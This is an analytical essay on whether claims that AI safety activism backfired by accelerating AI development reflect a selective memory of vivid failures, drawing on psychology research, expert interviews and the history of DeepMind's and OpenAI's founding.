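# Selection effects in the backfire narrative about AI safety activism

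## What is the backfire narrative, and what does the objection to it say?

The backfire narrative is the claim that early action on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) did more harm than good, chiefly by speeding up AI development. Early action means the research, funding, training, lobbying and campaigning that people began before there was agreement on what would help. These people feared that AI systems more capable than humans would escape human control and, in the worst case, kill everyone. According to the narrative, their warnings and money helped start the companies that are now racing to build such systems.

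The objection is that this record is selective. People retell a few spectacular backfires but take for granted the researchers the movement trained, the safety teams inside AI companies, and the government institutes that test new models. Both sides can point to real events, but they disagree about which events people remember and how much each one mattered.

Eight names recur in the dispute. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and quantitative reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good. ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026) traces it to Oxford academics such as William MacAskill about two decades ago, and to the ideas of the philosopher Peter Singer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research group that Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded in 2000, under another name, to work on safe AI. Open Philanthropy,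 now called Coefficient Giving, distributes Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's money and is the largest funder of AI safety work. DeepMind is an AI company that Google now owns. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff started in 2021, makes the Claude models. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and PauseAI campaigns to halt development of the most powerful ones.

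### The narrative and the people who hold it

Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, gives the fullest version of the narrative. Over two decades, he writes, advocates "caused exactly the fate they claim they want to prevent". In his account, they spread the belief that superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far outstrips any human, is achievable and enormously powerful. Entrepreneurs took up the claim about its power and set out to build it. The advocates' own networks then supplied the new companies with investors, grants and recruits. He compares the advocates to environmentalists whose opposition to nuclear power led to coal plants being built. He expects the same pattern with the US government. If advocates persuade the government that AI decides the future of humanity, he thinks it will develop AI for military use, as it has other powerful technologies.

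Landau-Taylor has long been on the edges of the rationalist community, the online circle around Yudkowsky's writing that overlaps with effective altruism. He reports that in 2013 he asked two of its leaders why a campaign to raise awareness would help, when it might inspire people to speed up the research. He says both accepted that this could happen. If his memory is right, at least some of the narrative predates the events it describes, so that part did not come from hindsight. He does not expect superintelligence soon himself, so he is judging the advocates by their standard of harm rather than his own.

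Some people well inside the field say similar things, including Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) recalls that the field planned to make faster progress on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) than on capabilities (making them more powerful). He concludes that it has "mostly pushed the world in the opposite direction". But he does not endorse the full backfire narrative, since he says in the series' second post that he is not confident the acceleration was bad for the world. His complaint is that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals should not hold great power.

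The blogger henryaj, an effective altruist since about 2013, wrote ruefully in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (July 2026) that "sometimes being right is worse". He draws a comparison with virologists, who were right that viruses are dangerous but whose experiments, he thinks, may plausibly have caused the COVID-19 pandemic. He concedes that the AI boom might have happened without effective altruists. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalists' forum LessWrong, wrote in 2023 that the community played a substantial part in founding the three companies, and that he would feel better about a world without them, though he was quite uncertain. The economist Tyler Cowen quoted the remark in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023) and said he would give it a different valence.

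Cowen's reaction matters for defining a backfire, which is an outcome in which people act to reduce AI risk but increase it compared with not acting. Someone who thinks faster AI is safe and good can accept every link in Landau-Taylor's chain and see no harm in the result. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes a faction, the effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible.

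Outside critics, including Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), have also accused the movement of speeding up AI. Its political opponents in the United States mostly make different charges. In September 2026 The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* accused safety advocates of overreaching and provoking opposition from a powerful coalition that includes President Trump. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* alleged a premeditated campaign for a government-mandated slowdown. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, called the movement an attempt to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans, according to Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*.

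These opponents fear that safety advocates will slow AI down, whereas Ngo and Landau-Taylor say that the advocates sped it up. These are opposite effects, though the two complaints can seem to reinforce each other when they appear in the same news story. The opponents add the claim about backlash to the backfire narrative, but a backlash counts as a backfire only if it left AI more dangerous than it would have been if the advocates had stayed silent.

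Beyond acceleration and backlash, *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* includes bad regulation, a greater risk of conflict between great powers, weak safety work that breeds false confidence, and an adversarial relationship between people and AI systems. It calls the founding of the three companies the most infamous case. Several other items on the list concern harms that may lie in the future, so nobody can yet count them among the effects of early action.

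### Harm, failure and the counterfactual

Whether an action did harm depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if nobody had taken it. Suppose a driver leaves the motorway to avoid a traffic jam, hoping to reach work at 9:00, and arrives at 9:20. Her colleagues can see that she is late, but they can't tell whether the detour made her later because they don't know when she would have arrived on the motorway. If she would have arrived at 9:05, the detour delayed her by fifteen minutes. If she would have arrived at 9:20 anyway, it made no difference. If she would have arrived at 9:50, it saved her half an hour, even though she still arrived later than she had hoped.

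Arguments about early action often confuse the same four verdicts. An action did harm if AI risk is now higher than it would have been without it, and only this is a backfire. An action failed if it missed its aim. OpenAI's board failed when it tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in late 2023 and he stayed, but it takes a separate argument to show that the attempt also made AI more dangerous. An action made no difference if the same outcome would have happened anyway, as might be true of a government testing institute that ministers would have set up without any lobbying. Finally, an action can help less than its backers hoped. For example, a company that adopts a safety policy and later loosens it may still have behaved better than it would have with no policy.

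Landau-Taylor's account of the advocates' record includes both the failed removal of Altman and the grants and investments that helped the companies grow. One commenter on *What just happened?* distinguished failure from harm. He wrote that MIRI's attempt to solve alignment did not make the situation significantly worse, whereas Open Philanthropy's funding of OpenAI did, in the view of writers he admires. Another asked what the balance between safety progress and capability progress would have been if nobody had publicly attempted alignment research. That is the right comparison for the field as a whole, but it is much harder to make than the driver's. She can compare herself with colleagues who stayed on the motorway, but we can't observe how AI would have developed without the advocates.

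### The objection, step by step

A selection effect is a distortion that arises because people notice, record or retell some cases more readily than others. The objection applies the idea to the history of AI safety:

1. Backfires are vivid, and it is easy to trace them to named people.
2. Successes are spread thinly over many people, or consist of things that did not happen.
3. So the cases that people remember are a misleading sample, with too many backfires in it.
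4. So the net record of early action is better than its reputation.

The net record in step 4 is the sum of all the effects of early action, good and bad, each weighted by its size and compared with what would have happened without that action.

The first two premises are plausible on their face. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 is a specific event that is easy to describe, and almost every telling of the narrative includes it. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (lukeprog, 2025) says the same funder has supported dozens of AI safety projects in ten years, but few outsiders could name five. Successes are also hard to attribute to one cause. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* credits the field's growth partly to deliberate recruiting and training and partly to the surge of interest that followed advanced language models, so no one person can be given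 the credit. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a 2026 post by a member of Coefficient Giving's staff, bases its claim of large effects on first-principles arguments, surveys and conversations. The post gives a funder's view of work it pays for, so it calls for some caution, but it shows what evidence of success tends to look like. A survey percentage is harder to turn into a story than a boardroom fight, and when a safeguard prevents a disaster, there is no event to describe.

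But harms can also be diffuse. A training programme that sends some of its graduates into capabilities work may speed up AI slightly, many times over, without producing a story that anyone retells. This is a problem for the step from 3 to 4.

Early action has total benefits B and total harms H, measured in the same unit, of which people remember b and h. If reputation is the sum of what people remember, it equals b − h, while the net record is B − H. The record exceeds the reputation by (B − b) − (H − h), the forgotten benefits minus the forgotten harms. Stated exactly, Premise 3 is that people remember a smaller share of the benefits than of the harms (b/B < h/H). Three invented cases satisfy it, each with 2 units of remembered benefit and 20 of remembered harm.

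| Total benefits (B) | Total harms (H) | Reputation (b − h) | Net record (B − H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | −18 | +10 |
| 10 | 20 | −18 | −10 |
| 10 | 40 | −18 | −30 |

In the first row, the objection succeeds completely, because early action did good overall despite its terrible reputation. In the second, the record is better than the reputation but still negative. In the third, people have forgotten four-fifths of the benefits and only half of the harms, as premise 3 requires, but the record is worse than the reputation because the forgotten harms outweigh the forgotten benefits.

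So step 4 needs a further premise about the sizes of the benefits and harms. If total benefits were at least as large as total harms, premise 3 would guarantee that the forgotten benefits outweigh the forgotten harms. But whether total benefits are that large is the point in dispute. A weaker premise, that the forgotten benefits are larger than the forgotten harms, would also be enough, but anyone who relies on it has to estimate both, and premises 1 to 3 provide neither estimate.

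The backfire narrative does not establish the net effect either, because even an accurate list of backfires does not show that they outweigh everything else. The size of the largest harm on the list depends on how much later powerful AI would have arrived if the advocates had kept quiet, which cannot be learned from anecdotes. If the difference is a few months, the total harm is much smaller, but if it is ten years, perhaps no plausible number of trained researchers could make up for it.

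### Timeline, 2000 to 2026

The dates up to 2023 come mainly from *Timeline of AI safety*. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo, gives the dates of the company safety frameworks, which are published policies that set out what safeguards a model's dangerous capabilities require.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute, later MIRI. |
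| 2010 | Yudkowsky introduces DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. |
| 2014 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, which brings AI risk to a wide readership. |
| 2015 | The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, holds a conference on AI risk in Puerto Rico; later that year Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others found OpenAI. |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes AI safety a focus area. |
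| 2017 | Open Philanthropy grants OpenAI $30 million. |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy starts yearly fellowships for AI researchers. |
| 2020 | OpenAI unveils GPT-3, a large language model that Dario Amodei pushed to scale up, partly on safety grounds. |
| 2021 | Dario and Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff found Anthropic. |
| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, using a training method that alignment researchers helped to develop. |
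| 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its safety framework. |
| November 2023 | Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, and the British and US governments launch AI safety institutes. |
| November 2023 | OpenAI's board tries to remove Altman and fails. |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its safety framework. |
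| 2025 | California enacts SB 53, which holds AI companies to their own published frameworks. |
| 2026 | Anthropic weakens its framework. |
| July 2026 | About 1,300 employees of AI companies sign a letter asking the US government to slow the automation of AI research. |
| September 2026 | The researcher Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning, several company heads call for a slower pace, and Trump dismisses the risk as a hoax. |

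## Are backfires remembered more than successes, or the other way round?

The objection depends on people remembering a larger share of the harms of early action than of its benefits. Psychologists have found several biases that would have this effect. Other biases favour successes, especially in the records that funders and training programmes keep of their own work. Nobody appears to have measured which tendency is stronger when people talk about AI safety, so most of the evidence comes from other fields.

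### Memory, bad news and blame

People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this habit the availability heuristic in *Availability* (1973). In one of their experiments, volunteers listened to a recording of 39 names, either 19 famous women and 20 less famous men or 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 listeners asked which sex had more names, 80 wrongly chose the one with the famous names. Another 86 listeners wrote down the names they could remember, recalling an average of 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others.

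The habit usually works, because common things tend to come to mind easily. It misleads people when fame or drama makes a rare thing memorable. ChatGPT has made OpenAI a household name, so anyone who knows that safety advocates helped to fund the company can easily recall an example of a possible backfire. No training programme for AI safety researchers is nearly as well known. However, Tversky and Kahneman's listeners over-counted famous people whether or not they had done anything bad, so a success at OpenAI would come to mind just as easily if people described it as one.

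Bad news also attracts more attention than good news. Claire Robertson and colleagues, in *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), analysed experiments in which the website Upworthy had tested different headlines for the same stories on its readers, about 105,000 headlines in all. For a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%.

This effect is small, and people may click on a story without passing it on. Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman came closer to measuring retelling in *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (2012). They followed almost 7,000 New York Times articles and found that positive ones were more likely than negative ones to reach the newspaper's most e-mailed list. Articles that evoked anger or anxiety were also more likely to make the list, while sad ones were less likely to. A story about donors who helped create the thing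 they feared can easily make people angry or anxious, so it might spread well even if readers generally prefer to share good news.

People who know how a decision turned out also tend to judge it by its result. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this outcome bias in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). They asked students to rate decisions such as a doctor's choice to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition, when 8% of patients die from the operation. The students gave higher ratings when told that the operation had succeeded than when told that the patient had died, although the doctor could not have known the outcome in either case. Only 20 students took part in the first experiment, but Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 people and found the bias again, even among people who said that outcomes should not count.

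Outcome bias affects blame more directly than it affects the count of harms. If Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI increased AI risk, it backfired, even if Open Philanthropy had good reasons in 2017 to expect the grant to make OpenAI safer. A defender of early action can't use outcome bias to explain that away. But the bias may lead people to see backfires where there were none. Someone alarmed by the race between AI companies in 2026 may regard every earlier contact between safety advocates and those companies as a blunder, including contacts that changed nothing.

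### Disasters that did not happen

People rarely thank anyone for preventing a disaster. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending in each US county with its votes in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had paid for disaster relief. It made no detectable gain from spending on preparation, although they estimated that each dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Over roughly the same period, the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and about $195 million on preparation.

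Successful work on AI risk would often look like preparation. If a company's testers find a dangerous flaw and fix it before release, the public sees an ordinary product launch. If the testers miss the flaw and someone exploits it, journalists can report when it happened and who was responsible.

However, voters may have reasonable grounds for withholding credit. They can see a relief cheque, but when a year passes without a disaster, they can't easily tell whether a flood barrier prevented one or no flood was coming.

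The dispute over the millennium bug, or Y2K, arises from this difficulty. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, and engineers feared that they would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the effort had been unnecessary, since countries and small organisations that had done little to prepare also had few problems. Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who worked on the repairs, replied to such arguments in a 2017 lecture, *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, saying that engineers had fixed many serious faults in time and that some they missed had caused harm. For example, because of a date error, a hospital laboratory in Sheffield gave more than 150 pregnant women incorrect estimates of their risk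 of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

Quiggin's comparison is the stronger kind of evidence because the unprepared countries roughly show what happens without preparation. It is imperfect, since countries that started late could use software that others had already paid to repair, and some depended less on computers. Nobody has even an imperfect comparison like this for AI risk, so advocates can claim that their precautions prevented any disaster that did not occur, and critics can say that there was never going to be one. The neglect of prevention is a good reason to look for hidden successes, but it doesn't show that there are any.

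### The "backfire effect" in political psychology

Political psychologists have had their own debate about backfires, which began with a memorable result in *When Corrections Fail* (2010). Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave students mock news articles that contained a misleading political claim, and some students also read a correction. In one article, President George W. Bush said that his tax cuts had increased government revenue. Among conservatives, 36% of those who read only the claim agreed with it, compared with 67% of those who also read the correction. The correction seemed to have strengthened the belief it was meant to weaken, which Nyhan and Reifler called a backfire effect.

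"When Corrections Fail" reported a backfire on tax cuts in an experiment with fewer than 200 students, but a correction about stem cell research in the same experiment produced none. Many writers still turned the result into a general rule that people believe their errors more strongly after hearing the facts.

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the effect on a much larger scale. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) reports five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 political issues, including the kind that seemed most likely to produce a backfire. They found no backfire on any issue. Corrections generally moved people towards the facts, even when the facts were awkward for their side. Nyhan has since written that backfire effects are rare.

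In this episode, a surprising backfire became famous, while the ordinary finding that corrections mostly work attracted less interest. The objection says something similar happened in AI safety. But Wood and Porter could show that the famous case was unrepresentative only because they ran the same test on 52 issues, and the founding of OpenAI can't be repeated that way. The argument over AI safety also concerns a few very large events, and a harm of that kind could be rare but still decisive.

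### How retelling changes the record

An invented example shows how retelling can distort a record. Suppose advocates take 100 actions to reduce AI risk, of which 10 backfire, 60 have no effect and 30 succeed. People retell a backfire with probability 0.8, an action with no effect with probability 0.05, and a success with probability 0.1. On average, they will tell 8 stories about backfires, 3 about actions with no effect and 3 about successes. Backfires make up 8 of the 14 stories, or 57%, although they were 10% of the actions.

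A listener who wants to work back from stories to actions needs one number above all: the chance that people retell a backfire divided by the chance that they retell a success. Call it *k*. The ratio of backfires to successes among the stories equals the true ratio multiplied by *k*:

(backfires told ÷ successes told) = *k* × (actual backfires ÷ actual successes)

In the example, *k* is 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8. Multiplying the actual ratio of one backfire to three successes by 8 gives the ratio the listener hears, 8 to 3.

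Suppose a listener hears 8 backfires and 3 successes but does not know *k*, the number of times more likely a backfire is to be retold than a success. If *k* is 8, successes outnumbered backfires by three to one. If *k* is 2, there were four backfires for every three successes. The two were equally common if *k* is about 2.7. So anyone who uses the selection effect to argue that successes were more common has to show that *k* is higher than that, not just that people prefer to retell backfires.

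Tversky and Kahneman's experiment gives a rough idea of how strong one such preference might be. Their listeners recalled 65% of the famous names and 42% of the others, so fame made a name about 1.5 times as likely to be remembered, which is well short of 2.7. But a story about AI safety may pass through several people before it reaches a listener. If each person favoured backfires by the same factor, *k* would be about 2.4 after two people and 3.7 after three, so a modest bias in memory could compound into a large one as stories spread. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows whether a figure for famous names in a laboratory applies to stories about AI companies.

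The value of *k* also depends on who tells the stories. The table below shows how three invented sources would report the same 100 actions. The critics have the retelling chances from the example above, the random sample includes every kind of action at the same rate, and the funder mostly publicises its successes.

| Source | Backfires told | No effect told | Successes told | Backfires as a share of stories |
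|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critics | 8 | 3 | 3 | 57% |
| Random sample | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10% |
| Funder | 1 | 3 | 18 | 5% |

Someone who reads only the critics and someone who reads only the funder could both repeat accurate stories and still disagree completely about the record. Both would probably find the random sample dull, because most of its stories are about actions that had no effect. The table counts every action equally, whatever its size.

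### Records that flatter the people who keep them

The people who know most about an AI safety project usually ran it, funded it or took part in it, so they have reasons to think well of it. A grant-maker who reviews her own grants is also reviewing her own judgement, and she may want to keep the project's staff as colleagues. Coefficient Giving, for example, surveys people in the field about programmes it funds. Its staff may look harder for benefits than for harms, even if they are honest.

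People can be tempted to judge good and bad effects by different standards. A commenter on *What just happened?* called this "a kind of accounting fraud", in which people take credit for the good effects of speeding up AI but say that the bad ones would have happened anyway. In the post itself, Ngo similarly complains that people inside AI companies imagine counterfactuals in which their own safety work was necessary, and that they can always find one because there are so many possible futures.

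Surveys can also miss the people for whom a project went badly. Suppose 100 people complete a training programme, and five years later 60 still work on AI safety and 40 have left. The programme helped 80% of those who stayed and 25% of those who left, or 58 people in total. Its staff still have current addresses for most of those who stayed, so 45 of them answer a survey, but only 8 of those who left do. If the respondents are representative of their groups and answer accurately, 36 of those who stayed and 2 of those who left will say that the programme helped. The staff can then use accurate answers to report a success rate of 72% (38 of 53), although the programme helped only 58% of the people who completed it.

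Even a complete survey may give the wrong answer, as the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study suggests. The project, which ran near Boston from 1939 to 1945, aimed to keep boys out of crime. Each boy who received help had a counsellor, and many also had tutoring, medical care and places at summer camps. The project's founder, the doctor Richard Cabot, was convinced that it would do good but wanted a proper test. According to NZ Skeptics' *Is Counselling Useful?* (1995), the organisers arranged the boys in 325 pairs of similar age and background, then chose one boy from each pair at random to receive help and kept the other as a control.

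For *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (1978), McCord traced the boys in middle age, comparing 253 who had remained in the programme after 1942 with the 253 matched to them. In 1975 and 1976, she searched for all 506 in the records of courts, mental hospitals and alcohol treatment centres, and contacted the men themselves. According to NZ Skeptics, about two-thirds of the treated men felt that the project had improved their lives, and most had fond memories of their counsellors.

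The treated men did worse than the untreated men on several measures. The same number in each group, 168, had a conviction as an adult. But among the men with criminal records, 78% of the treated group had committed more than one crime, compared with 67% of the control group. The treated men also had less prestigious jobs and were less satisfied with them. They showed more signs of alcoholism and serious mental illness, had more stress-related disease, and died younger.

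Some of these differences may be due to chance, since McCord compared the groups on many outcomes. Brandon Welsh and colleagues went back to the death records and reported in 2019 that the groups did not differ in mortality. Their study looked only at age and cause of death, according to Northeastern University, so it does not settle whether McCord was right about crime. The case that the programme did harm is weaker than it looked in 1978, but neither follow-up found the benefit that most of the treated men believed they had received.

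The project had money, careful staff and good intentions, and McCord (2009) used it in *Cures That Harm* to argue that every social programme needs a scientifically credible evaluation. She suggested that the help might have done damage by, for example, making the boys depend on their counsellors or raising hopes that later life disappointed. Zane (2016) re-examined these explanations nearly forty years after her first report. The men themselves could hardly have detected such effects, because they couldn't compare their lives with the ones they would have had without a counsellor.

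Graduates of an AI safety fellowship are in the same position. They can truthfully say that they liked their mentors and found good jobs, but they can't observe the careers they would otherwise have had. The Cambridge-Somerville organisers wanted to help the boys, so the men were at least describing the intended outcome, but an AI safety fellowship aims to reduce a risk to everybody. A graduate who moved to a well-paid job making AI more powerful might sincerely say that the programme had helped her, and a survey would record her answer as a success.

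### Credit for steps not taken

Researchers can sometimes do the most good by not pursuing an idea. In a comment on Ngo's second post, Jan Kulveit of the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) in Prague wrote that the group discussed ways to make language models more capable at a retreat in early 2023, including giving them a scratchpad for working through problems. Its members decided not to write these ideas up and continued with theoretical work. For the next few years, the group struggled to keep staff and raise money, though its funding improved in 2026. Kulveit concluded that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken", and thinks the group might have become larger and better known if it had pursued the ideas.

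Ngo's own examples include MIRI, which kept its research private by default because it worried about helping AI developers. Another is a researcher known as Janus, who knew about chain-of-thought prompting (getting language models to reason step by step) more than a year before it became common. Ngo understands that she did not publicise it widely for fear of speeding up AI. If worry about AI risk led MIRI and Janus to hold back, any delay they caused is a benefit of the movement that its critics are likely to overlook.

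However, the delay may have been small. Other people discovered chain-of-thought prompting, and it became common despite Janus's silence. Keeping quiet delays a discovery significantly only if no one else is close to making it. Otherwise, the person who keeps quiet makes a real sacrifice with almost no effect on AI development.

It is also hard to prove that a researcher had a dangerous idea and kept it secret, since anyone can claim to have done so. One commenter proposed that researchers publish a hash of each such idea, a short code computed from a text. The code does not reveal the text, but the author can release the text later and show that it matches. Another commenter had considered doing this and decided against it. He wrote that a researcher would also have to show that the idea was good, which could take a lot of writing or even experiments.

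In the same discussion, Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that people can observe the effects of acting more easily than the effects of not acting. He thinks this biases their later assessments towards action, especially action that gives them more power to act again. Marks defends much of the safety work done inside AI companies, so he was acknowledging a bias that favours his own side.

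Kulveit's observation supports the selection objection because it identifies benefits that people forget. Marks's observation gives some support to the backfire narrative because it suggests that people who joined or funded AI companies overrate what they achieved. But his argument depends on whether people look for benefits or harms, since actions also leave visible harms. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, for example, is now far easier to criticise than a decision to keep the money would have been. The bias Marks describes is therefore probably strongest when people assess their own careers and weakest when their opponents assess them.

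Reputations within the field follow a similar pattern. Daniel Kokotajlo is widely admired for leaving OpenAI and warning the public about it. Kulveit pointed out that a more far-sighted Kokotajlo would never have joined, and few people would have heard of him. Another commenter added that outsiders usually can't tell a person who refused to work at an AI company from one who couldn't have got the job. In the same online discussion, Habryka, the head of LessWrong, disagreed, saying that having worked at such a company, especially on capabilities, considerably damages a person's reputation in Habryka's closest circles.

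Ngo would like the field's leaders to write honest accounts of what they did, but few have. He gives some credit to Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, for publishing a defence of that work, but found it too defensive to be a neutral assessment. He says that almost none of the others who most influenced the field, including Yudkowsky, have written a retrospective. The missing accounts would probably include some successes too, but people have more reason to put off writing about decisions they regret, so backfires are likely to be overrepresented among them.

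### What 17 experts called mistakes

The closest thing to direct evidence about AI safety is *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), a set of interviews with 17 people in the field, held between March 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, McLean asked whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes or was making any now. The table shows how many people raised each main criticism and what that criticism would imply if correct.

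| Criticism | People | If the criticism is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Too much abstract theory and too little evidence | 9 | Work failed or achieved less than it could have |
| Too insular | 8 | The field missed allies and ideas |
| Poor messaging | 6 | Campaigns failed, or possibly backfired |
| The three leading AI companies probably should not exist | 5 | Early action backfired, if it caused their founding |
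| Too much deference to a few leaders | 4 | Errors spread more easily |
| Too close to the AI companies | 3 | Researchers' judgement suffered |
| Calls for a pause in AI development | 3 | Campaigns could backfire |
| Neglect of public outreach and policy | 3 | The field missed opportunities |

The founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind is at the centre of the backfire narrative, but it came only fourth. Those who raised it did so forcefully. Daniel Filan said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". Adam Gleave thought that the community's record "quite possibly has been harmful for the world". But Jamie Bernardi said that OpenAI might have done good overall, because ChatGPT gave the world experience of AI and got policymakers interested.

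Most of the other complaints concern failure or wasted effort. For example, two people disliked MIRI's reliance on idealised mathematical models. Evan Hubinger defended it by saying that there used to be no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. If he is right, some of his colleagues were judging old decisions by what became possible later. Even if he is wrong, wasting years of research is a failure rather than a backfire.

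So when McLean invited these experts to talk about mistakes, the most dramatic backfire did not keep them from raising duller criticisms. This is modest evidence that a few vivid stories do not dominate memory, at least among specialists. But specialists know about hundreds of projects that a newspaper reader has never heard of, so the result may be weak evidence about anyone else.

The counts are also rough. McLean did not discuss every subject with every person, so at least 5 of the 17 regretted the companies' existence. He chose people partly for their seniority and range of opinions, and partly because they were easy to reach. Everyone he interviewed took the risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available. He warns readers to treat the results as his interpretation of loosely structured conversations.

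For the question of memory, the largest gap is that McLean's list had no question about the field's past successes. He asked people to imagine how the field might prevent a catastrophe in future, but his only questions about the past were about mistakes. Even if all 17 people had named the founding of OpenAI, that would not show that they remembered backfires better than successes.

### A study that would measure the difference

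To compare how often backfires and successes are retold, a researcher would first need a list of actions compiled without relying on stories about them. She could draw actions at random from public grant databases, lists of training programmes, campaign records and lobbying disclosures. The list would need to stop a few years before the study, perhaps in 2022, to give the effects time to appear. Decisions not to act rarely produce paperwork, so she would have to look for them separately in interviews and private notes.

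Next, a panel would classify each action as a backfire, a success or an action with no clear effect, and say how confident it was. The panel should include people who support the backfire narrative and people who reject it. Before giving a verdict, they would need to write down what they think would have happened without the action. Where the two camps disagreed, the researcher should report both classifications. The panel would probably never agree about the founding of OpenAI, but it might agree about a small workshop or a research grant.

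The researcher could then count how often people retold each action in newspapers, online forums, funders' reports and company publications. She should count ten articles that copy one source as a single retelling, and compare actions of similar size, because a $30 million grant will attract more attention than a $30,000 one whatever its results. The ratio of the two retelling rates would give *k* for each type of publication.

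She would need a large sample unless the bias was extreme. Suppose 10% of actions backfire and 30% succeed, and people retell 20% of the backfires and 10% of the successes, so that *k* is 2. A sample of 300 actions would contain about 30 backfires and 90 successes. The difference between the two retelling rates would be only about 1.3 times its standard error (the usual measure of chance variation), too little to rule out luck. With 1,200 actions, the difference would be about 2.5 times its standard error, which is normally enough to be persuasive.

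A simpler experiment could test memory directly by asking AI safety workers, journalists and members of the public to list, in five minutes, every result they could think of from efforts to reduce AI risk. This neutral question would avoid the limitation of McLean's interviews. The researcher could also ask some participants, chosen at random, for mistakes and others for achievements, to see which they could list more easily. If journalists listed mostly backfires and AI safety workers mostly successes, much of the dispute between them might come from having heard different stories.

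## How far did AI safety advocates cause the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic?

Accounts by historians, journalists and the parties to a lawsuit leave no doubt that safety advocates influenced, advised or funded founders of each of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It is harder to tell which of these contacts mattered, because someone who read a warning about AI and met an investor through the person who wrote it might have started the same company anyway.

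### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle roughly the full range of tasks that people can. Legg first came across AGI in a talk that Yudkowsky gave in 2000, according to an article that Wei Dai, a cryptocurrency pioneer and longtime opponent of Yudkowsky's strategy, cites in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025).

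Mallaby (2026), in *The Infinity Machine*, describes how DeepMind's founders raised money. According to the Millicosm blog's *Book Review*, which summarises his account, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Peter Thiel. Mallaby, who interviewed Thiel, writes that the endorsement "meant a lot" because Thiel had known Yudkowsky for about six years and Yudkowsky had never recommended a company to him before. Thiel invested $1.85 million, according to Salon. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder whom Yudkowsky's blog posts had persuaded to worry about AI, invested the following year.

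This causal chain is short and has named witnesses, but its first and last steps are weak. In 2000 Yudkowsky did not yet believe that AI was dangerous. He had just co-founded MIRI, which first aimed to bring about superintelligence as quickly as possible, on the assumption that a smarter mind would also be more moral. If his talk led Legg towards founding DeepMind, the cause was enthusiasm for AI rather than early action on its risks. By 2010 Yudkowsky had turned to the safety problem, but a commenter on *What just happened?* says MIRI as a whole had not.

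DeepMind might have found its money some other way. Thiel had helped to found the Summit, and Hassabis and Legg both spoke there in 2010, so they could have met him without Yudkowsky's help. Mallaby also says that Luke Nosek, Thiel's colleague at the investment firm Founders Fund, was the main force behind the firm's first investment in DeepMind.

The market for AI companies soon changed too. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history, Thiel had decided by late 2012 that AI was too expensive and too mainstream to invest in further. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, although Facebook had offered more. If every investor had turned Hassabis down in 2010, he could perhaps have raised the money by 2013. On that guess, the advocates brought DeepMind's founding forward by at most three years. But some of the later enthusiasm was for what DeepMind had already achieved, so Hassabis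 might have had to wait longer.

### OpenAI

Before they founded OpenAI in December 2015, Musk and Altman had both said that AI could destroy humanity. In August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Early in 2015 Altman praised the same book on his blog and called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had developed many of their ideas together, so the book is one clear route by which safety advocates influenced the founders. But Ngo, who knows the field's history well, says he does not know how Musk first became involved.

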